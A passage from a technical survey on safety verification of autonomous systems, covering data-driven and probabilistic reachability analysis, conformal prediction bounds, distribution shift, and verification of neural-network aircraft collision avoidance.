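Let the vehicle follow x' = Ax + Bu + w with unknown matrices A and B. The engineer puts the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X₋, the inputs in U₋ and the next states in X₊. If W₋ contains the unknown disturbances, then

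X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋ + W₋.

Each disturbance lies in a known zonotope, so W₋ lies in a matrix zonotope, which is a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices. Call it M_w. Solving for A and B gives a second matrix zonotope,

M = (X₊ − M_w) · pinv(X₋ ; U₋),

where pinv is the pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square) of X₋ stacked on U₋. M contains every pair of matrices consistent with the data, including the true pair. This requires recordings that vary enough for the stacked matrix to have full row rank. If the driver never turned the wheel, for instance, the data could not show how steering affects the car. The next reachable set is

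Rₜ₊₁ = M(Rₜ × Uₜ) ⊕ Z_w,

where Rₜ × Uₜ contains every combination of a reachable state and an allowed input, and Z_w is the disturbance zonotope. Since M contains the true model, each Rₜ contains the true reachable set.

A case with one unknown number shows how this works. Suppose a car's offset follows e' = ae + w, with a unknown, |w| ≤ 0.05 m and a perfect camera. On a test track, the offset goes from 1.00 to 0.52 m in one recording and from 2.00 to 0.98 m in another. The formula gives

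a = (1 × 0.52 + 2 × 0.98)/(1² + 2²) ± 0.05 × (1 + 2)/(1² + 2²) = 0.496 ± 0.030,

so a lies between 0.466 and 0.526. From an offset between 0.9 and 1.1 m, the car's next offset lies between about 0.37 and 0.63 m. If a were known to be 0.5, the range would be 0.40 to 0.60 m.

This range for a is slightly too wide. The first recording limits a to between 0.47 and 0.57, and the second limits it to between 0.465 and 0.515, so only values from 0.470 to 0.515 fit both. The matrix zonotope also includes values outside that range because it lets the disturbances in the two recordings vary independently, even though a must be the same in both. Alanwar and colleagues remove such values with a constrained matrix zonotope, whose equations link the recordings. On a system with five state variables, this raised the computing time from about 0.008 to 12.5 seconds.

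Measurement error is harder to include. It enters the data once directly and once multiplied by the unknown A, so a bound on v alone does not bound the combined term. Alanwar and colleagues offer a practical method that needs only the bound on v, and it produced the tightest sets in their example. But its guarantee holds only if the recordings include the most extreme model errors.

For nonlinear systems, one method fits a linear model to the data and adds the range of the model's errors on the recorded points. It then adds a margin for states between those points, proportional to the distance to the nearest recording and to the steepest slope of the true dynamics. The suggested practical estimate of that slope is the steepest change between recorded points. Without noise, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

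Alanwar and colleagues tested this nonlinear method on a small autonomous research car whose position came from a motion-capture system. The inputs were the car's steering angle and speed, and the data came from earlier drives in other scenarios. They assumed a disturbance bound of 0.05 in each position coordinate. As written, their zonotope has a single generator, so it includes only disturbances that are equal in both coordinates. The computed sets contained the car's true path, but each set covered only one step ahead, so the test gives little evidence of how the sets would grow over several seconds. It also did not determine whether the car would stay safe.

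### Which assumption to make

Reachset conformance needs no noise bound in advance, but it shows only that the model covers past recordings. The data-driven method covers every future run if the noise bound is right and the real system belongs to the assumed class. Alanwar and colleagues compared the two methods on their five-variable system after raising the noise sixfold. They acknowledge that their own sets were conservative, especially with so much noise, but argue that conformance cannot guarantee that unseen measurements will stay inside its sets.

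Both objections are sound. In the lane-keeping example, nothing in the first run indicated what would happen in the second. And an engineer who could state a reliable worst-case wind for the data-driven method would already know much of what conformance is meant to find. Work published in 2026 strengthens both approaches, but each still depends on its main assumption.

### Coverage of unseen runs

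Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, calculate how likely a conformant model is to cover a new run. Suppose the linear program has d unknown lengths and n recorded runs. In general, at most d of the runs determine the solution, and removing any other run leaves it unchanged. Now add one new run to the n recordings. It can fall outside the sets fitted to the others only if it is one of the d or fewer runs that determine the solution for all n + 1. If all the runs come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the new one, so on average

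coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1).

The lane-keeping example has two unknown lengths and two runs, so the guaranteed average coverage is only one third. With 199 runs it would be 99 percent. A second formula gives a confidence level for a particular data set. It has the same form as the one Lin and Bansal used for learned value functions. For a pendulum with five unknown lengths, 500 runs guarantee 95 percent coverage with confidence above 99.9999 percent. Raising the coverage to 98 percent takes about 1,160 runs.

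The ConfID method can also enforce stricter kinds of conformance. Reachset conformance checks each time step separately, so it may explain one reading with a strong gust and the next with no gust. Trace conformance requires a single sequence of disturbances and measurement errors to explain the whole run. This matters for feedback control because the controller responds to the whole sequence of readings. The two lane-keeping runs meet the stricter condition. In the second, a wind of 0.08 m at both steps and camera errors of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 m produce all three readings.

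In tests on a simulated pendulum, the reachset-conformant model covered 99 percent of unseen runs step by step but reproduced none of them as a whole. The trace-conformant model reproduced 98 percent as a whole. Simulation conformance, the strictest kind, requires the model to reproduce the measured states as well as the outputs.

Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with a simpler baseline that puts a box around the prediction errors and rescales it using held-out runs. They gave each method 200 runs and repeated the test with 50 different data sets. The table gives the average coverage of unseen runs and the size of the sets relative to ConfID's reachset-conformant model. The robot data are real measurements from an industrial arm.

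| System and type of conformance | Guaranteed average coverage | ConfID coverage | ConfID set size | Box coverage | Box set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, trace | 92% | 97% | 1.01 | 91% | 1.30 |
| Quadrotor, simulation | 95% | 98% | 1.67 | 97% | 1.75 |
| Robot data, trace | 97% | 98% | 1.00 | 96% | 1.10 |

For the quadrotor, the reachable sets were 1 percent larger under trace conformance than under reachset conformance, and 67 percent larger under simulation conformance. Nonlinear models also need an allowance for linearisation error. Without it, a simulation-conformant quadrotor model covered about 70 percent of runs at the highest noise level. Including it raised coverage to about 96 percent but made the sets up to 1.3 times as large.

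These figures are far from a worst-case guarantee, since 97 percent coverage means that three runs in 100 leave the computed sets. The safety proof does not cover those runs, although they are not necessarily failures. Guaranteeing fewer than one such run in a million on average, with five unknown lengths, would take about five million recordings. Lützow and colleagues also state that the guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions, so a coverage figure from dry-road recordings does not apply to icy roads. When the measurements are noisy, the guarantee applies to the measured values, not the true states.

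### Tighter sets of models

The main weakness of the data-driven method is how quickly its sets grow. Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, using a five-variable linear system with 150 recorded samples and steps of 0.05 seconds. Over 6 steps, the data-driven sets were on average 4.0 times as wide as those computed from the true model, and over 20 steps (one second), 79.5 times as wide.

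Much of this growth comes from lost dependence, meaning that the calculation may use one model from the set at one step and a different model at the next, although the real system follows the same model throughout. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of possible switches by first computing the sets at a few widely spaced times, then using each of these as a starting point to compute the sets in between. The table gives the average width of their sets relative to the true model's sets when they used five long steps.

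| Horizon (steps of 0.05 s) | Short steps only | Five long steps, then filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 79.5 | 15.0 |

Both versions are sound if the disturbance bound holds. A faster version uses a neural network to fill in the sets and gives only a 95 percent statistical guarantee.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (Xie, Fawzy and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the set of models itself. Matrix perturbation theory bounds how far the important directions of a matrix can turn when noise changes its entries. The paper applies such a bound to every model in the set and finds that the bound falls as the recorded states and inputs grow relative to the noise. In the one-number example, starting the two recordings at 2 and 4 m instead of 1 and 2 m would likewise have halved the uncertainty in a, from 0.030 to 0.015. Engineers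 should therefore record strong manoeuvres, although a real car may not behave linearly in them.

The analysis also gives a way to use fewer generators. A plain matrix zonotope has at least one generator for every recorded step, but the equations that link the recordings leave far fewer independent directions. Xie and colleagues enclose the allowed factors in a smaller zonotope and use it to build what they call a nullspace matrix zonotope. For their system, which has five state variables, one input and five directions of noise, the new set needs only 30 generators, however long the recording.

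With the smaller of the two data sets, the new method took 0.0035 seconds to compute five steps, compared with 0.0065 seconds for the plain matrix zonotope and 146 seconds for the constrained one. Its reachable sets were much smaller than the plain method's and only slightly larger than the constrained method's. On a system that switches between two linear modes and converges, the new method's sets also converged, but the plain method's sets grew without limit.

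Both papers still assume a known disturbance bound, and a bound that is too small can go unnoticed. Suppose the true value of a in the one-number example is 0.48, and the engineer assumes disturbances of at most 0.01 m instead of 0.05 m. The plain formula then gives 0.490 to 0.502, which looks precise but excludes the true value. A constrained set would reveal the mistake, because the ranges from the two recordings, 0.51 to 0.53 and 0.485 to 0.495, do not overlap. With only the first recording, the constrained set would also not reveal the error, since a single recording is consistent with any disturbance bound.

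## Reachable sets with a stated probability

When the worst-case disturbance is unbounded, hard to find or too large to be useful, reachability analysis can instead compute sets that contain the vehicle's state with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbances have no finite bound, so the states a vehicle could reach under all of them fill the entire state space (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*). A camera that feeds a neural network may have a largest possible error, but finding it may require strong assumptions (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*). Even a known worst case can be too loose to use, because one very unusual image then widens the sets at every step.

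### Random variation and ignorance

A probability depends on a model of the errors, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the lane-keeping car with K = 0.5 starts 0.10 m to one side of the centre and fails beyond 0.25 m. At each step the camera error is −0.20 or +0.20 m and the wind shifts the car by −0.05 or +0.05 m, with all four combinations equally likely. The car can fail within three steps only if the worst combination occurs at all three. If the errors are independent from step to step, the chance is (1/4)³, or 1.6 percent. If each error keeps its first value for the whole run, as with a crooked camera and a steady wind, the chance is 1/4, or 25 percent.

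Each figure describes random variation (aleatory uncertainty) under one model. Uncertainty about which model is right comes from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and recordings can reduce it. Giving the two models equal weight would produce 13 percent, which is wrong under either model. Without better information, an analyst can justify only a range, from 1.6 to 25 percent.

### The probability of reaching failure

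Stochastic reachability computes the chance of failure for a given model. Let pₖ(x) be the chance of entering the failure set F within k more steps from state x. It is 1 inside F, and p₀ is 0 everywhere else. Outside F,

pₖ₊₁(x) = the average of pₖ over the possible next states.

This is dynamic programming. Like the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, it works backward one step at a time, but it averages over the disturbances instead of taking the worst one. For the car with independent errors and one step left, the chance is 1/4 at offsets above 0.20 m and zero at 0.20 m or less. With two steps left, it is 1/16 at offsets above 0.10 m and up to 0.20 m. With three steps left, a car at 0.10 m has a 1/4 chance of moving to 0.20 m, where the chance is 1/16, so the result is 1/64, or 1.6 percent again.

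Abate and colleagues solved the problem this way for switching systems in 2008, according to *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014). The calculation requires the full probability distribution of the disturbances. If the controller has not yet been chosen, the calculation also requires the true state, as the Hamilton–Jacobi game does. When the exact answer isn't needed, an analyst can use any function that is never below the true failure probability as an upper bound, as *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) does.

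### Interval Markov models and probability boxes

An interval Markov model replaces each exact probability with a range. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build one from recordings of a vision-based vehicle. They divide the states into small cells and the perception errors into bins, then count how often errors from each bin occur in each cell. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical formula, turns each count into a range of probabilities. Software then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour consistent with those ranges.

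The result is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the vehicle is safe with probability at least 1 − β. In the lane-keeping example, if the recordings show only that the worst pair of errors has a 20 to 30 percent chance of occurring at each step, the chance of three in a row is between 0.8 and 2.7 percent.

That range excludes the true figure for the crooked camera, which is 25 percent. Peper and colleagues' model draws a new error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current cell. This independence assumption is wrong for a crooked camera, so more recordings would narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

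*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a second way to obtain the intervals, using a Lipschitz bound (a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between nearby states). This method replaces sampling error with an assumption about smoothness, and it can add transitions that never appear in the sampled data.

A probability box uses an upper and a lower curve to bound the chance that an uncertain quantity is below each value. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) distinguishes free boxes, which allow any distribution between the curves, from parametric ones, which assume a known family, such as the bell curve, with uncertain parameters. Separate boxes for the errors of two sensors do not describe how those errors depend on each other. If each error exceeds its limit at most 5 percent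 of the time, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 10 percent. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) carries a refined version of these boxes through a neural network, along with limits on the dependence.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses N recorded errors to compute a bound that holds for a new error with a chosen probability. It needs no model of the errors and assumes only that the recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors drawn independently from a fixed distribution meet this condition.

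Suppose an engineer sorts the N recorded errors together with the new one. Because they are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error is therefore

k/(N + 1),

and ties can only raise this chance. To allow a miss rate of α, the engineer takes k to be (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and uses the k-th smallest error as the bound. This works only if k is at most N, which requires

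N ≥ 1/α − 1.

For 95 percent, α is 0.05 and the minimum is 19 recordings. The bound is then simply the largest of the 19 errors.

A vehicle needs a bound that holds throughout a run. The errors within a run are not exchangeable, since a camera that misreads the lane in one frame will probably misread it in the next. One solution is to compute a separate bound for each time step from the errors recorded at that step in many runs. In a run of 50 steps, the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the 50 separate chances (the union bound). To keep that sum to at most 0.05, each bound can be given a failure chance of at most 0.05/50, or 0.001. The formula then requires at least 999 calibration runs.

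The other solution is to give each run one score, its largest error at any step. The scores of separate runs are exchangeable even when the errors within a run are not. A bound on the score of a new run covers all 50 steps at once, so 19 runs are enough. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses one such score for all steps and state variables, with a separate scale for each. It bounds the errors of a neural network that predicts whole runs, then widens the network's reachable set by that bound.

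### Why few runs can give a wide bound

The minimum of 19 runs makes the bound valid but not necessarily tight. Suppose sun glare causes a camera error of 1 m in 2 percent of runs, and the error never exceeds 0.2 m in the others. A bound of 0.2 m would cover 98 percent of runs. With 19 runs, however, the bound is the largest score, so there is a 32 percent chance that glare in at least one run raises it to 1 m. With 999 runs, the bound is the 950th smallest score. Glare would have to occur in at least 50 runs to raise it to 1 m, and it is likely to occur in only about 20.

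A bound based on few runs can also be too small. The 95 percent coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets, and any particular set can do worse. If scores are continuous, the largest of 19 covers less than 95 percent of new runs for 38 percent of calibration sets (0.95¹⁹). With 100 runs, Huang and colleagues put the chance of coverage below 95 percent at 43.6 percent. They therefore use the second largest score as the bound instead of the fifth largest, which gives at least 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence. This stricter guarantee needs at least 59 runs.

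Coverage measures how much of the probability a set contains, not how far outside it the remaining runs can end. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studies the extra conditions under which a set that contains most of the probability is also close in shape to the true reachable set. Without those conditions, the 5 percent of runs outside a 95 percent set could end anywhere, including far inside the failure set.

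### Bounds that depend on the state

One score per run usually gives the same bound at every step. If a camera is accurate on a straight road but poor in a bend, the car then has to be safe under the bend's looser bound everywhere. Existing methods scale the bound by time step, which helps only if the car always reaches the bend at about the same time. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the state space into regions and gives each its own bound. Geng and colleagues extended the method to regions in several variables.

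A run's score in each region is its largest perception error there. The engineer assigns region i a miss rate αᵢ, with the rates adding up to α, and uses conformal prediction to find the region's error bound ηᵢ. By the union bound, the chance that the error exceeds the bound in any region during the run is at most α. A reachability tool then treats ηᵢ as the worst-case error whenever the state is in region i. The resulting sets contain the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

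Every extra region takes a share of the allowed miss rate. If a 5 percent miss rate is split equally among seven regions, each region needs at least 139 scores. More regions can therefore make the bounds looser, so it matters where the boundaries are placed.

Geng and colleagues search for the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random change. Each of 1,000 candidates consists of cuts along the state variables and a miss rate for each region. The algorithm gives each candidate a penalty equal to the sum, over all recorded states, of

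γᵗ wᵢ ηᵢ,

where wᵢ is the number of recorded states in the region and γ is about 0.9, so that errors early in a run count more. It keeps the better half, then refills the population by mixing the cuts and rates of surviving candidates and changing some at random. This repeats for 100 generations. The final bounds come from separate runs, because boundaries chosen to fit a set of runs would make the errors in those same runs look too small.

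The regions add computation because the reachability tool must split any reachable set that overlaps two of them into two branches with different error bounds, as it does at a change of mode. If there are too many branches, the tool groups those whose sets have nearby centres and encloses each group in one Taylor model.

### Mountain Car and a lidar racing car

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel images with added blur, and a second network controlled the car for 90 steps. Of 4,000 runs, 500 were used to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The table compares some of the regional results with the best and worst time-based ones. "Total width" is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all steps, and "coverage"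 is the share of test runs that stayed within the error bounds.

| Error bounds | Total width | Largest width | Time (hours) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions, equal miss rates | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| 7 regions, searched miss rates | 4.362 | 0.114 | 282.7 | 94.8% |
| 4 regions, searched miss rates | 5.254 | 0.166 | 110.6 | 95.2% |
| 2 regions, searched miss rates | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96.4 | 95.2% |
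| Time-based, best of four | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |
| Time-based, worst of four | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49.1 | 95.3% |

With seven regions, the sets had a total width 21 percent smaller than the best time-based sets but took about five times as long to compute. With only two or three regions, they were wider than the best time-based sets. The coverage figures slightly below 95 percent are consistent with sampling error, which is about half a percentage point for 2,000 test runs.

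The second test used a tenth-scale racing car taking a corner over 50 steps, or 5 seconds. A neural network and a particle filter estimated the car's heading and distance errors from 21 lidar readings, and the controller always steered fully left or fully right. Set size here is the total area of the boxes covering the car's possible positions.

| Error bounds | Set size (m²) | Closest distance to a wall (cm) | Time (hours) | Coverage |
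|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 regions, searched miss rates | 2.456 | 20.95 | 212.5 | 97.5% |
| 8 regions, searched miss rates | 2.469 | 21.12 | 211.0 | 97.4% |
| 4 regions, searched miss rates | 2.596 | 16.55 | 225.7 | 97.1% |
| Time-based, smallest set | 2.469 | 19.82 | 195.5 | 94.6% |
| Time-based, greatest distance | 2.479 | 19.99 | 198.0 | 94.7% |

The gain is much smaller here. The best regional set is only 0.5 percent smaller than the best time-based one, and the proven distance from the wall is about a centimetre greater. Coverage was above the target, probably because the union bound over regions is loose, so tighter bounds may be possible.

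Merging branches had a larger effect. With at most 25 branches per step, the calculation took 49 hours and proved only that the car stays at least 9 cm from the wall. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and proved a distance of 20.95 cm, the same as with at most 500, which took 336 hours. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branching, so merging later branches enlarges the sets where the car has more room.

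Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images in Mountain Car as a test under distribution shift, meaning a change in the conditions that produce the data. The perception network had trained on clear images, so the blur was new to it. But the calibration runs and the test runs had the same blur, so they were exchangeable. The experiment shows that the bounds work for a poor perception network, but it does not test what happens when conditions change after calibration.

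### Probabilistic zonotopes

Some disturbances have both a bounded part and a random part without a limit. A probabilistic zonotope represents the two together:

z = c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ + ν₁h₁ + … + νₘhₘ

The factors αᵢ lie between −1 and 1, as in an ordinary zonotope, and the factors νⱼ follow a standard normal distribution. To compute a reachable set, the analyst cuts off each νⱼ at a value that depends on the chosen confidence, which produces an ordinary zonotope. For three state variables and 99 percent confidence, the published formula gives a cut-off of about 2.9 standard deviations.

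*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these sets to extend the data-driven method that propagates every linear model consistent with the recordings. It separates disturbances that occurred during the recordings from future ones. The past disturbances are fixed, so the data and prior knowledge can narrow down their possible values, which shrinks the set of possible models. Future disturbances remain random however much data there is.

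In a simulated system with two state variables, the reachable set after four steps had an area of 115.2. The earlier data-driven method gave 221.4, and a newer method with worst-case bounds gave 151.6. With the true model, the area would have been 15.6, so most of the area comes from uncertainty about the model. A million simulated runs all stayed inside the sets.

The confidence applies to each step, so the guarantee for a whole run is weaker. If each set of disturbances, and the set of models, may fail with probability δ, the guarantee over k steps is 1 − (k + 1)δ. With 99 percent confidence per step, the guarantee over 50 steps is only 49 percent. Raising it to 95 percent over the same 50 steps requires a δ of about 0.001.

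Modares and colleagues also tested the method on a tenth-scale car-like robot. They derived the sets from 261 one-step samples from three runs and tested them on a fourth. Coverage was 96.4 percent for the 90 percent target and 98.2 percent for both the 95 and 99 percent targets. They conclude that the guarantee held on real data, but coverage was below the 99 percent target.

The shortfall means little in such a small test. The length of the fourth run isn't reported, but the shortest run that fits all three percentages has 55 steps, with two misses at the lowest target and one at each of the others. If every step had exactly a 99 percent chance of success and the steps were independent, there would be at least one miss in 55 steps 42 percent of the time. But if the true chance were 95 percent, there would still be at most one miss about 23 percent of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish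 a 99 percent set from a 95 percent one. Successive steps of one run are also related, so the effective sample is probably even smaller.

On the robot, Modares and colleagues also found that disturbance sets estimated from a single run were too small for other runs, so they had to combine data from several.

### A changed controller

A new controller can take the vehicle to states that were rare in the calibration runs. In the lane-keeping example, offsets recorded with K = 0.5 would never exceed 0.30 m, but the same errors can push the car to 0.70 m with K = 1.5. A bound on the recorded offsets would therefore fail after the change, while a bound on the wind would still hold because the wind does not depend on the steering.

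Huang and colleagues fit a linear model to recorded runs, then use it to predict each calibration run from its starting state and commands. Each run's score is its largest prediction error, with errors scaled for each variable and time step. The reachable set combines the model's predictions for all allowed starting states and commands with a zonotope that covers the prediction error. Apart from mistakes in the fitted model, this error depends only on the disturbance, so it should change little under a new controller.

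They tested this on a simulated system with five state variables over five steps, and compared it with two methods that calibrate a bound directly on the states, one using the fitted model and the other using only boxes around recorded states. The target probability was 95 percent. In the hardest test, each run started at a corner of the starting set and received the constant command that drove the system furthest away.

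| Test runs | Prediction error | Direct, with model | Direct, without model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at the corners | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| New feedback controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and extreme commands | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The drawback was a final set about six times as large in volume as those of the direct methods. It was still smaller than the set from the earlier data-driven method, even though that method received the true disturbance bound. The earlier method's final volume was 2.6 times as large for one kind of noise and 47 million times as large for another. In five dimensions, the second ratio corresponds to about 34 times the width in each direction. The earlier sets have to contain every allowed run, while the new ones may miss 5 percent.

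To get a strict guarantee under a new controller, the analyst must enlarge the sets by twice the largest effect of the model's errors, but Huang and colleagues do not yet have a way to bound that effect from data. Perception error is harder to handle because it may depend on the state. For example, a car that weaves sees the lane markings from angles that a steadier car does not. Waite and colleagues assume that all calibration runs use the installed controller, and leave runs from other controllers to future work.

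### Changed weather

Fog or snow changes the distribution of the errors, so none of the scores above remains exchangeable. *When Environments Shift* (2026) raises the same problem for a vehicle that predicts how other road users will move, and concludes that the vehicle cannot simply reuse the calibration data. Hashemi and colleagues allow for a limited change by assuming that the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the old one.

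The simplest such distance is total variation, written τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If a bound covers 98 percent of runs under the old conditions and τ is at most 0.03, it covers at least 95 percent under the new ones. The engineer therefore calibrates for a miss rate of α − τ instead of α, which in this example is 2 percent instead of 5. By the rank argument, this raises the minimum number of runs from 19 to 49. Hashemi and colleagues' formula adds a small correction for the number of runs.

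The method stops working when τ reaches α. Suppose the calibration runs contain no fog and 10 percent of winter runs do. Then τ is at least 0.10, and no bound from the calibration data can guarantee 95 percent coverage, since the errors in every foggy run could be larger than any on record. The highest coverage the method could guarantee is below 90 percent. It therefore suits small changes, such as the gap between a good simulator and the real vehicle. The user also has to supply τ, and cannot learn from the calibration data how different next winter will be.

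Peper and colleagues instead collect runs in the new environment and check whether the old interval model still applies. For each cell, they start by treating all error probabilities as equally plausible, update this belief with the new data, and calculate the chance that the new probabilities lie within the old intervals. In their experiments, the method could tell unchanged environments from changed ones. They summarise the result by the median over all cells, because cells with little data would otherwise make the confidence misleadingly low. However, the median can be high even if up to half of the cells completely mismatch the old model, and these might include the cells nearest to failure. Their formal guarantee relies on the most conservative version of the check, not on the median.

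An engineer who has runs from the new conditions can also recalibrate. Nineteen foggy runs are enough for a new 95 percent error bound, where the 95 percent is an average over calibration sets. The existing reachable sets still apply unless the new bound is wider than the old one. In that case the engineer has to compute them again, which took about 200 hours for 5 seconds of the racing car's motion.

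## Sensor error in aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the first applications of neural-network verification, and researchers still use it to test new methods. A collision-avoidance system advises the pilot in the last minute or so before a possible collision. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Researchers have trained neural networks to give this advice and have tried to prove that an aircraft following the advice stays safe. Most of these studies assume perfect sensors. The failures they find would therefore occur even without noise, but their safety proofs may not hold with noise.

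### What the systems sense and advise

Large aircraft have carried the collision avoidance system TCAS since the 1990s. TCAS follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, instead looks up a score for each possible advisory in a large table. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, gives vertical advisories such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, gives turn advisories as well as a smaller set of vertical ones.

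Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* where the measurement errors come from. The system sends a radio signal to the other aircraft (the intruder) and calculates the distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. The reply gives the intruder's altitude only as a rounded number. The system has to estimate the bearing from differences in the signal's strength and phase, which is difficult. The bearing errors are correlated in time, so a bearing that is wrong now will probably still be wrong a second later. Many aircraft also broadcast their position from satellite navigation.

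Engineers compute the ACAS X table by dynamic programming. The calculation averages over random intruder accelerations and pilot delays, but it treats the current state as known. ACAS X allows for measurement error only when it uses the table. Its tracking software lists possible states with a probability for each, and ACAS X averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities. For example, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the intruder is slightly above and a 40 percent chance that it is slightly below. If moving towards the intruder scores −10 and moving away scores −1, then "climb" averages −6.4 and "descend" averages −4.6, so the system advises a descent.

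The verification studies leave out this averaging and give the controller a single estimate of the state, so they test a compressed table rather than the whole of ACAS X.

### Compressing the table

The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and certified aircraft computers have little memory. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source examples, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, because some of the ACAS X systems were not public. They based these on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, but *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes VerticalCAS as only "loosely modeled" on the real vertical logic.

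VerticalCAS chooses an advisory from the intruder's relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally, and the previous advisory. Its table covers 36.4 million states and takes up 1.22 GB. Nine networks, one for each previous advisory, take up 103 KB and choose the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time. However, the networks handle only intruders in level flight, while the table covers 39 values of the intruder's vertical speed. The networks are about 300 times smaller than the part of the table for level flight. For the early ACAS Xu prototype, 45 networks were about 1,000 times smaller than the table. Katz and colleagues still describe such compression as research, and the standardised version of ACAS X uses a table.

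Reluplex, the exact solver mentioned earlier, produced the first proofs about these networks in 2017. Each proof covered only single outputs, for example showing that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks, because a correct first turn may still come too late, and the network may reverse it a second later.

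### Following an encounter through cells

To cover whole encounters, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the VerticalCAS state space into 653,600 cells, each with a small range of relative altitude, vertical speed and τ. For every cell and every previous advisory, the network verifier Reluval found all the advisories the network could give anywhere in the cell. This took 5.5 hours of processor time.

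The reachability calculation then starts from every cell at τ = 40 seconds, when the system begins to give advice. For each cell and each possible advisory, it computes the region where the aircraft could be one second later and marks every cell touching that region as reachable. It also adds intruders that appear from far above or below at any time.

Marking whole cells makes the calculation pessimistic. Suppose a cell covers states in which the intruder is 300 to 310 ft above and the aircraft is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. If the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 ft/s², after one second the intruder is 304.1 to 316.1 ft above and the aircraft's vertical speed is between −12.2 and −10.2 ft/s. If all cells are the same size, this region overlaps four of them, which together span 20 ft and 4 ft/s. The extra width carries into the next step, much as in the wrapping effect.

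Even so, the method proved VerticalCAS safe against intruders in level flight. If the pilot responded to each advisory with a fixed typical acceleration, the vertical separation was at least 390 ft when τ reached zero. The intruder might then keep flying alongside, so the calculation continued until the reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later, which extends the proof to all later times.

Julian and Kochenderfer then let the acceleration vary by up to δ either way. At δ = 5 ft/s², the smallest separation was 101 ft, just above the limit. At δ = 6 it was 12 ft, which does not settle whether the system is safe, because the sets are over-approximations. A δ of 5 is fairly generous, since it includes every response to an advisory that the original table allowed for. When there was no advisory, however, the proof covered pilot accelerations only up to 8 ft/s², while the table had allowed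 for 10.7.

A three-second pilot delay made near-collisions reachable even at δ = 0. Suppose the intruder is just above the aircraft and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The aircraft climbs above the intruder, so the network reverses its advice, and the pilot again responds late. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against a second reversal, they were able to prove the system safe with the delay.

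HorizontalCAS has a smaller safety margin. Reachability analysis proved a separation of at least 1,046 ft if the aircraft flies at 200 ft/s, the intruder flies straight at 185 ft/s, and the pilot turns at exactly the advised rate. When the turn rates could vary slightly, the calculated reachable states included a near-collision. Networks retrained to give advice more readily stayed safe with variations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they also gave more alerts. When the two speeds were equal, the method could not prove safety.

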